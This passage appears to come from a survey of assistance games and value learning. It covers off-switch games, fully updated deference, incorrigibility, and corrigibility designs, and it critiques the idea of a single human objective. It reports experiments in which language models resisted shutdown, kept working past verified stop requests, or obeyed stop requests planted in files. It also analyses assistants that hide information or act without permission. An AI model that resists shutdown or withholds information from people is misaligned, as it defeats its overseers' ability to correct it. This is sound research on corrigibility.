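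Even so, an assistant with exactly the person's goals will sometimes hide information. Emmons and colleagues call an action interference if it tells the person less than another action with the same effects on everything else. They found three reasons for it:

1. The assistant knows something it has no other way to communicate. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on their computer. It removes the others from the list, and the person picks one that works.

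2. The assistant wants to learn a preference. A person has to choose between two similar computers for a job. The assistant makes one look like a different type, to find out which type the person would prefer in future. The person loses only a small benefit from picking the better of the two, but the display has misled them.

3. The person makes mistakes. Of two settings for a command, one is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual says which setting is better and by how much, while a summary says only which is better. By the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, a person who reads the manual scores 3.86 on average, and one who reads the summary scores 3.93.

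The third result depends heavily on the formula. A person who reads only the summary treats every choice as if 4 were at stake, so they take more care over small choices and slightly less over large ones. Real people might make fewer mistakes with a summary because it's shorter, but the formula doesn't include length.

If the assistant has no private information, or can send the person unlimited messages without penalty, at least one optimal pair of policies involves no such interference. If both can send such messages, the assistant also doesn't need to mislead the person to learn their preferences. But reading messages takes time and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice.

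Emmons and colleagues also proved that interference is never necessary if it is judged by the assistant's whole policy. If the person knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that won't work, they learn more from the shorter list than from the full one. But they have to know the policy, since an assistant hiding the cheapest versions could produce the same list. Someone who catches an assistant hiding information therefore can't tell from that alone whether it shares their goals. Emmons and colleagues suggested that assistants should disclose when they interfere and let users override it.

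In a simulation, a person chose among five products, and the assistant knew things about some of them that the person did not. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products and so making the choice itself. With a more reliable person, it did better by hiding fewer, because hiding a product wasted what the person knew about it.

### Learning to work together

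Ananthakrishnan and colleagues dropped the assumption that the human and the assistant start with a shared understanding. In their version, the two play the same game many times and have to work out over time what the human's actions mean. In each round, the human acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both see the reward they have earned. The human's preference can change from round to round.

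Even with only ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies to consider. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found efficient learning algorithms, one for each player, whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless two classes of computational problems are the same, which most experts doubt.

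Halving the average shortfall from that 63% takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the players agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of human actions to policies for the assistant.

The guarantee applies only if the human also follows the prescribed algorithm, which real users have no reason to do. It also assumes that the assistant sees a correct score after every round. A booking assistant sees only what the traveller says or does after the trip, and would need another likelihood to infer a score from that.

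### Russell on perfect alignment

Stuart Russell, who helped develop CIRL, explained the general idea in a 2019 book. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he again argues that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. This uncertainty can also give a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

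In October 2026, Russell commented on OpenAI's decision to scrap the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," he said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report on his remarks, he regretted introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014. People took it to mean building machines that match humans perfectly and know exactly what they want, which he considered unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers could align a system once and leave it to run.

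This is more cautious than the 2016 paper, which ended by calling for machines that provably converge to the right purpose. But it is consistent with the design, because a robot in an assistance game can act well without knowing θ exactly. When the human makes one paperclip and one staple, the robot learns only that θ lies between about 0.446 and 0.554, and making 50 of each is the best choice for every value in that range. The robot must still interpret the human's action correctly, and the theorems assume that it can.

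Russell called for governments to require certification of AI models before release, as they do for airliners. He criticized an alternative proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow the pace of AI development.

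## Deference and shutdown under uncertainty

Researchers who favour assistance games claim that a machine that is unsure what people want will let them correct it and switch it off. Most goals give a machine an incentive to resist. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off even if it doesn't value its own survival. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* lists three requirements for a safer machine: it must stop when someone uses the off switch, neither block nor force the use of the switch, and otherwise do its job well.

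### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this incentive in a very small assistance game. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot can

- act at once, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- announce its plan and wait, after which the human either lets it act or switches it off.

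A rational human lets the robot act only when U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)]

Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, so waiting is worth at least as much on average as acting or switching off. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

Suppose a booking assistant is about to buy a ticket that it can't return, and U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Buying the ticket at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the assistant waits, the traveller approves a good ticket and stops a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The gain of 4 comes from the traveller stopping bad purchases. Waiting is valuable for the same reason as asking "money or time?", since the traveller's decision tells the assistant something about θ.

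The gain from waiting disappears if the switch is unrelated to U. If lightning turned the assistant off half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the assistant should buy the ticket at once. A robot that models the human as a random part of its surroundings will likewise see no gain in waiting for the human's decision.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), a sceptical review of the arguments, describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that seems to conflict with this result. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one. In Thornley's setting, the agent's choice changes only the probability of a press, whereas in the off-switch game waiting also improves what happens when nobody presses, because the human lets only good actions through.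 Thorstad compares this kind of preference to that of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when his owner asks.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the traveller makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever ticket it is. Waiting is then worth 6 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. The table shows how this limit changes when the assistant is more confident and when a bad ticket does more damage.

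| Probability that U is +10 | U otherwise | Value of acting | Value of waiting | The assistant waits while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −10 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
| 0.97 | −10 | 9.4 | 9.7 − 10e | 0.03 |
| 0.97 | −100 | 6.7 | 9.7 − 12.7e | 0.24 |

When the stakes are equal, as in the first two rows, the assistant waits only if it is more likely to be wrong than the traveller. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought that not waiting was sometimes right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has fairly little uncertainty about what it should do, and giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

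For a normally distributed belief about U, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they proved that the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(override)

The slope measures how quickly the human's chance of giving permission rises with U. An override is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The robot therefore does better to wait when it is very uncertain and the human's decisions depend strongly on U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution and allows any pattern of human error. The robot's choice then depends on just five statistics.

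Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mostly modelled human error with the Boltzmann formula, in which higher stakes mean fewer mistakes. At β = 1.39, the traveller would decide wrongly about this ticket about one time in a million, so an assistant that is 97% sure would still wait. But if the traveller has misread the plan, a larger U won't make the decision more reliable.

A designer can't solve the problem simply by making the assistant less sure than its evidence warrants. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.97, the designer lowers the assistant's estimate to 0.6, and the traveller errs one time in ten. The assistant then waits and earns 8.7 on average, instead of the 9.4 it would have earned by acting. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number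 of actions they could choose from. A small loss from waiting can also stop the assistant from deferring. With a probability of 0.97 and a traveller who never errs, waiting gains only 0.3, so an assistant that loses 0.5 by interrupting the traveller would buy the ticket without asking.

### Fully updated deference

An assistant that keeps learning moves from the first row of the table to the second. Once it is certain of U, it gains nothing by waiting for a person to decide, even one who never makes mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the problem of fully updated deference. He argues in *updated deference* that uncertainty makes a machine defer only until it has learned what it can from people, after which it will optimize for whatever objective it has inferred.

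Expecting to learn can have this effect before the machine has learned anything. Suppose the assistant still gives the good ticket a probability of 0.6, but expects to be able to study the traveller's habits and then judge the ticket with an error rate of 3%. Deciding for itself later is worth 6 − 10 × 0.03 = 5.7, while leaving the decision to a traveller who errs 10% of the time is worth 5, so the assistant already prefers to keep the decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their result assumes the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U.

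Yudkowsky's essay considers several ways to preserve the machine's deference:

1. The designer could make the machine believe that it can't learn more from people. But it defers because it expects people to act on the true objective, and if they do, it can learn from watching them.

2. People's behaviour could suit all the remaining candidate objectives, so that it doesn't reveal which is true. The machine could then probably find something that suits all of them even better. If the only candidates are paperclips and staples, for instance, it could make half of each without consulting anyone.

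3. The machine's uncertainty could be of a kind that no observation would resolve. It would then average over the candidates and behave as if it had one fixed utility function, just as Dewey's value learner does with V.

4. The machine could believe that its own reasoning about the objective will end in the wrong place, even after it has taken this belief into account. The essay compares this to a puzzle in decision theory in which a reliable predictor tells someone that whatever they choose will turn out to be wrong. It suggests this as a direction for research and offers no working design.

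This matters only because the machine's conclusions could be wrong. According to the essay, a designer who could write a prior that reliably led to the true objective would have solved the larger problem, and could let the machine learn at any speed. The off switch is for designers who can't be sure their prior will do so. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It has a reason to let people correct it about the colour, but not about making paperclips, because every objective it considers possible favours them.

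### Whether a good assistant should obey

If a machine has learned correctly, its refusal to obey a mistaken order is a benefit. A self-driving car should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who turns on manual driving by accident. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this argument as a game in which a human repeatedly orders a robot to take an action. The robot treats the orders as evidence about the human's reward parameters, θ, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under its posterior.

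"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that a robot that infers a human's preferences from their orders, and acts on those preferences, does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, provided its model is correct. The best robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. With a less reliable human, it eventually obeys only when the order is right. In simulations, humans who made more mistakes gained more from such a robot in the long run, but the gains took longer to appear because their orders were poorer evidence of their preferences.

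There is a good argument that disobedience is not always a fault, but it relies on the robot having a correct model of what the person might want. Suppose a robot controls the heating and assumes that a person wants a room either as hot or as cold as possible. The person wants it comfortable and says "leave it as it is". That is not the best action under either objective the robot considers, so it will not obey, however often the person repeats the order.

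Milli and colleagues found that when a robot's model lacked some of the features the human cared about, the robot obeyed less often than it would have with the true model, and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than a blindly obedient one. They therefore advised designers to include too many features rather than too few.

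They also found advantages in a simpler robot, which ignores the prior and adopts the θ that makes the orders most probable. A wrong β doesn't change its actions. It also obeys its first order if some θ within a very large limit makes that order the best choice. They used this property to design a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks what fraction of them it would have obeyed if each had come first. If the fraction is well below one, its model is probably missing something, and it obeys from then on. In simulations, the test helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

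### A robot with the wrong sign

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents games in which a programming error removes the robot's incentive to defer. In the simplest, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error and values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. That robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because both values are higher than the safe action's 1.

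The human loses 50 in the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which reduces the average by 2.5. Even if every other case gave the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so the human expects a loss whatever they do. Letting the human recommend shutdown before the risky action takes effect doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects 54 from carrying on and 0 from stopping.

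Carey then considered a robot hard-wired to stop when told to. The human recommends the safe action first and then shutdown. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one starts the risky action, stops when told to, and earns 0. The game is now worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

The off-switch theorem is still correct, but it assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are right. The faulty robot is certain that a harmful action is good, so it expects to learn nothing useful from the human's instruction. Carey's example also depends on the size of the loss. If the risky action could lose only 10, the human could expect a gain even without the hard-wired stop. The example proves that learning from people is not enough to guarantee deference, but it doesn't estimate how often real errors would have this effect.

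Hard-wiring is also an incomplete solution, because the faulty robot would still prefer to avoid any position where people can stop it. If the game lets it do so, the human again expects a loss. Rewarding shutdown generously makes the working robots shut down too, so the human gains nothing from the game. Making the robot indifferent to shutdown, as Armstrong proposed, works if avoiding the switch leaves it worse off, but fails if avoiding the switch benefits it even slightly.

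Carey also found a case in which Milli and colleagues' test fails to detect a bad model. Suppose a robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts every order correctly and passes the test, but then takes the bad action every time. Carey wanted a shutdown mechanism small and simple enough for programmers to verify, within a system that has no incentive to remove the mechanism even if the system's prior or reward function is wrong. He thought such a system was feasible but did not design one.

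### When each side knows something different

The human in the original game knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption but keeps the human perfectly rational. In its main example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows whether their computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

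| The person's system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, a person with the old system should refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. A person with the new system should agree, so the average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead asks only about code for the new system and runs code for the old one without asking, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. No other pair of policies does as well, so an assistant with exactly the person's goals will sometimes act without permission.

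Part of the benefit is that the person can infer from the assistant's request that the code is for the new system. If the assistant could say which kind of code it had, the person could make the right decision in all four cases, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that if the assistant can report everything it has observed, or if the person already knows everything the assistant knows, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always waits. But if the assistant knows everything the person knows, there is an optimal pair in which it never waits. This last result is fully updated deference again, in a game where both players may be uncertain about the world.

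Between these extremes, better information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always waits and the average is 1. If the person knows the full number, the best plan averages 1.33, but the assistant runs one of the two kinds of code without asking. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can also make it wait less. A designer who wants more deference therefore can't assume that better-informed people or better communication, short of a full report, will produce it.

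### Making deference a goal of its own

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, abandoned the attempt to derive deference from uncertainty. The paper first shows that, for a certain class of problems, no single reward function can make an agent that maximizes it accept shutdown, leave the switch alone, build only successors that do the same, and otherwise pursue its intended task in every problem of the class. In these problems, shutting down gives a reward of 0 from then on, another action permanently replaces the reward with a very high constant, and some states that people consider catastrophic give a positive reward.

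The result depends heavily on the action that replaces the reward with a constant. An agent that maximizes the reward it will receive has a reason to take that action. Dewey's agents judge plans by their present utility function, so they would not count the new constant as a gain. The shutdown part of the proof applies more broadly, since any agent that expects more than 0 from continuing will prefer to continue.

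Nayebi's alternative adds up five separate scores, which reward the agent for

1. waiting for a human's decision
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding actions with large or irreversible effects
5. doing the task.

The weights ensure that no gain on the task can make up for lying or failing to wait. If the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the fourth score is either 0 or −1, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough. Waiting scores +1 and acting alone scores −1, so waiting adds 86 to the total, while the other scores can lower it by at most 85. When the booking assistant is 97% sure and the traveller errs one time in ten, an ordinary utility maximizer buys the ticket. This agent waits, even though waiting lowers the expected value of the task from 9.4 to 8.7.

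An agent that always waits for human approval would also wait for approval from a toddler in a car. Nayebi proved that accepting correction and being useful are logically independent. If a person approves every proposal without looking, an agent that always asks can still do harm. Nayebi's proof that the agent does no net harm on average therefore also assumes that the person stops any action they expect to be worse than shutting down, and that shutting down is not itself harmful on average. Thorstad calls the loss of performance from such designs a safety tax, and argues that designers need better evidence of how much machines would resist shutdown before they can judge whether the loss is justified.

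The guarantee survives small errors in the learned scores. With the weights above and perfect planning, the chance of a failure in one step is at most about 9.3 times the largest error in the total score. An error of 0.01 allows a failure rate of up to about 9%, although larger gaps between the weights would lower this limit. The bound uses the largest error over every possible history, and a learned score that is accurate on ordinary histories can still be badly wrong on a rare one. The conditions for the guarantee are harder to meet for agents that act over many steps. If the agent's discount factor is one half or more, increasing the weight on waiting isn't enough to meet them.

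Nayebi also proved that no program can decide, for every possibly modified agent, whether the agent will ever violate these rules. Checking for violations within a limited number of steps is feasible.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) takes a similar approach to deference over many steps. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and it has an incentive to ask because of the rewards it learns from, not because it is uncertain about what the human wants.

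### Tests of deference in 2026

Thorstad considers tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) the most comprehensive evidence on whether current models accept shutdown. The researchers gave thirteen models maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and kept working on further problems between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to accept shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate study of three models, researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance. Thorstad therefore attributes much of the resistance to unclear instructions, and adds that the models would have caused no harm by continuing.

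In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in more varied situations. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of programming work and observed what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature to confirm it came from the authorized operator. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the source of the recordings.

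The researchers also ran trials without the signature check, and others in which they planted a false request in a file or query result that the model read while working. When the request was planted, the correct response was to carry on. The table gives the results for one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped for a planted request |
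|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

These rates don't test the off-switch theorem, because nobody has shown that the models choose by averaging over possible objectives. But the models face a similar problem, since a request to stop is good evidence of what the operator wants only if it comes from the operator, rather than from a stranger who hid it in a file. Without a way to tell these requests apart, the models that stopped most readily for the operator's requests also tended to stop for planted ones.

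In recordings of real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to comply with a shutdown request came after the check had confirmed the request's signature. The models' most common stated reason in those sessions was that the task came first, although Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons don't establish motives. In one trial, Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine, then postponed shutting down because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it.

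## Whether there is a single human objective to learn

Value learners and assistance games can account for people who choose badly, but they assume there is a true objective, θ, that the machine would benefit from learning. Critics doubt this because a person's values may have no common scale, preferences change, people choose things they don't endorse, and different people want different things.

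### Values without a common scale

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a person choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. If the options were equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would make the person prefer to move, but they may well still have no preference. No utility function can represent this, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

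An agent that is unsure which of several utility functions is right still assumes that one of them is. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.5 to a utility function that scores staying in one's country 1 and leaving 0, and 0.5 to the reverse. Both options average 0.5, so the smallest pay rise abroad makes the agent recommend leaving. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects that assistance games can represent doubt about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri argues that there is no correct exchange rate between values such as liberty and equality for a machine to discover.

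Choice data can hide these gaps. A perfectly rational rater who has to choose between two incomparable options can look like one who makes mistakes, as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out. In a Boltzmann model, the rater's wavering would appear as a small difference in value or a low β. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) concludes that preference data can't reveal people's values in such cases, because people have no preference between the options.

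One reply is to make θ richer. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a separate reward for each of several values and the weight each person gives to each value. They tested this on simulated firefighters and on route choices in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. Somebody still has to list the values in advance, and each person's weights combine the rewards into a single score, so every pair of options remains comparable.

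If an agent has no fixed weights for a person's values, its designer has to choose another rule for selecting options. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi that keeps every option that is best under at least one possible weighting. If several remain, the person's second-order values may settle the choice. Suppose staying scores 10 for freedom and 0 for security, leaving scores 0 and 10, and moving to a third country scores 4 on both. Under any weighting, either staying or leaving has a weighted average of at least 5, so Levi's rule excludes the third country. A rule that excludes an option only if another is better on every value would keep it.

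Spizzirri argues that keeping the values separate only postpones the problem, because the system still has to choose one option when it acts. This is serious for a content-moderation system, which has to balance free expression against safety and can't ask a person about every post. It matters much less for the would-be emigrant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant would help them make an informed choice without claiming to know which option is better.

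They also accept ordinary reward functions for narrow tasks such as travel planning, where people are usually willing to trade time against comfort. Such a function is therefore fairly safe to use for the trip-booking assistant. For harder choices, a partial ranking can describe the person's preferences accurately, but a machine that has to decide alone still needs a tie-breaking rule from its designer.

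### Preferences that change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues model a person whose θ can change, partly because of what the machine does. In one example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. At the start, Bob gives 10 to each step in which the system leaves him alone and −100 to each step in which it shows him a conspiracy theory. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives −100 and 100 instead. Over three steps, the totals are:

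| Whose preferences count | System leaves Bob alone | System shows conspiracy theories | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at the start | 30 | −300 | Leave him alone |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show them |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 | Show them |

Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time roughly match the second row, because they count each click as the user makes it. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual training of chat models to the third row, because raters judge an answer after reading it.

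The numbers that may make the first row seem obviously right also fit Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her personal-trainer program can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she is glad of them and would want them even when tired. Many people would side with the later Diana, although they sided with the earlier Bob, and a formula that uses only the numbers can't give both answers.

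Counting only people's initial preferences doesn't stop a machine from changing them, either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. A machine that serves this preference encourages him to write, and keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate a poet's life.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences count and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence in some cases or was too cautious to be useful. One allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as the machine doing nothing. This rule protects Bob, but it also leaves Diana on the couch.

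A utility function may still fit a person whose preferences change. Dewey's utility functions cover the whole history, which can include changes in what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues proved that once a designer has chosen a utility function over such histories, the problem can be rewritten as an ordinary one with a single fixed reward function. But each of the three rows of the table would lead to a different fixed reward function, and the rewriting doesn't help the designer choose between them. An uninfluenceable learning process also requires this choice, because somebody must first decide which Bob defines the objective.

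Some changes in preference don't require this decision. The traveller who came to prefer night trains after trying one may have had the same goal all along, and a machine can aim for what such a person would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this approach for changes that come from learning or reasoning. They reject it for people who take up a new way of life or whose wishes have adapted to an oppressive environment, because their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones.

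### What people choose, like and would want on reflection

Suppose a user asks an assistant to help them eat well and to refuse any later request for fast food. A week later, the user asks for a burger. The assistant should order it if θ means what the user chooses now, but may have to refuse if θ means what the user endorses, because the user had asked for help resisting such choices.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that choices are a poor definition of values. In one test, a child points to one of two trays of treats, knowing that they will get the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and get the one with two. Defining preference by choice would imply that these children want fewer treats. Similarly, a drug addict can want a drug and also want not to want it.

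Past choices also don't show how a value applies to something new. American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld that decision. To judge whether landowners lost anything they cared about, one needs to know why they wanted to control the air.

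Sotala's alternative definition comes from reinforcement learning, which distinguishes the reward for a situation from its value. The value includes the later rewards a learner expects to follow from that situation. Sotala suggests that the brain groups situations partly by this value, and that the resulting concepts carry good or bad feelings. Under this definition, human values are the concepts that people have come to value for their own sake because the situations they cover have brought rewards.

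These feelings depend on context, as a value function should. Rats usually dislike an intensely salty taste, but they want and like it when they are short of salt. Wanting and liking can also occur separately. Sotala's preliminary conjecture is that liking deserves more weight, because craving something without enjoying it seems closer to a compulsion. Whether the assistant should order the burger would then depend partly on whether the user would enjoy it.

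The definition helps explain how values extend to new situations, but feelings can spread in ways that people regret. Sotala describes someone who turns down trips to the zoo for fear of seeing a snake, and later becomes anxious about any situation that might lead to an invitation. If θ is simply the feeling attached to each concept, a machine should help this person avoid invitations, even though the person might much prefer to lose the fear.

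θ could also stand for coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Carroll and colleagues describe this as what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up "farther together". Yudkowsky proposed it for humanity collectively, but it can also apply to one person. Under this definition, the person who fears snakes might well want help overcoming that fear.

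Nobody has ever been in this ideal state, so the machine can't observe anyone's choices there. The designer has to specify how people's present behaviour counts as evidence of what they would want, and what counts as thinking better. Spizzirri raises a similar problem for philosophers who define moral truth as the result of a rational procedure. These philosophers disagree about which procedure to use, and data on people's behaviour can't determine who is right.

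A richer θ doesn't resolve this objection. As with a language model's predictions, the designer would still have to specify which the machine should follow when a user's choices, feelings, endorsed wishes and wishes after reflection conflict.

### One objective for many people

Even if each person has a single objective, a machine that serves many people needs a way to combine them. The usual argument for adding up utilities is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose the machine and all the people satisfy the axioms of expected utility and share the same beliefs, and the machine prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Then, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, its utility function must have the form

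U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that someone who didn't know which of these people they would be should consider each equally likely. But equal weights mean little until somebody has put the utility functions on a common scale.

Suppose that has been done for three friends who want to travel together, and that an assistant knows exactly how much each of them values each trip:

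| Trip | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 10 | 5 | 1 | **16** | 1 |
| City | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Mountains | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | **4** |

Adding up the scores favours the beach. In a majority vote, the city beats each of the other trips by two to one. A rule that protects whoever does worst favours the mountains. The assistant has nothing left to learn about the friends, but it can't book anything until someone chooses a rule.

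The designer also has to decide what the scores should measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users say they would enjoy a chat model that writes copyrighted short stories. This wouldn't show that those users think such a model should exist, all things considered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, and that judgements about harmful content might come from the people it affects most.

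More broadly, they propose that society have many systems, each following norms that the people concerned had agreed for its role, instead of one system that serves humanity's combined preferences. People would then negotiate the choice of rule openly, but hard conflicts would remain. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects that the norms for a role can themselves be incommensurable. Spizzirri gives the example of telling a chat model to be helpful and harmless, which states a conflict without resolving it.

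### Refining values as well as discovering them

A defender of these designs can reply that θ is only an idealization. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has one true reward function, but they still treat it as a useful abstraction in part of their argument. How useful it is depends on the decision. A single θ is probably good enough for choosing between a train and a flight, but it would mislead a machine advising the emigrant, because it would imply that either one country is better or the two are equally good.

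Another reply, from London and Mohseni, is that people can improve their values by thinking about them in more detail. Suppose a traveller's best option is a week in Italy, which they value at 6, but they haven't considered whether to spend it in a city or in the hills. They expect that, on reflection, one would be worth 8 to them and the other 4, but they don't know which. Choosing Italy without reflecting is worth 6 on average, while reflecting first is worth 8 because they can then pick the better one.

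London and Mohseni proved that reflection has a positive expected value whenever someone is uncertain in this way and their present valuation equals the one they expect to have after reflection. This is because the better of two unequal options is always worth more than their average. Their basic result assumes that reflection uses no resources. If it does, the person should stop once the next round would use resources worth more than its expected gain.

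Refinement can sometimes resolve a conflict between values without putting them on one scale. Suppose a woman can stay near her ill father, which scores 6 for family and 3 for career, or take a job abroad, which scores 2 and 7. She then thinks of doing the same job mostly from home, which scores 7 and 8. This scores higher than both other options on both values, so she doesn't have to decide how much of one value to give up for the other. London and Mohseni proved that refinement can produce such an option, but not that it will.

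Refining what people want can also ease conflicts between them. In an example from London and Mohseni, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. On reflection, the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can divide the orange accordingly. London and Mohseni proved that, in a model of bargaining over a divisible resource, both sides can expect to gain from this kind of refinement if there is some chance that they value its parts differently. If the three friends found a trip they all ranked first, they wouldn't need to choose between adding, voting and protecting the worst-off.

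These results give an assistant a reason to help people think through a conflict before asking them for weights. But they still partly rely on a fixed θ. The basic model assumes a complete ranking of all fully described options, so refinement is much like discovering a more detailed θ. The version with several values drops the common scale but still gives every option a score on each value.

London and Mohseni's results concern refinement, which makes a person's existing commitments more precise. They don't cover experiences that transform what someone cares about. An assistant that suggests new distinctions could cause either kind of change. It might help a traveller realize that they have always preferred the hills, or talk them into preferring the hills because hotels there are easier to book. Its designer would have to specify which changes count as refinement.
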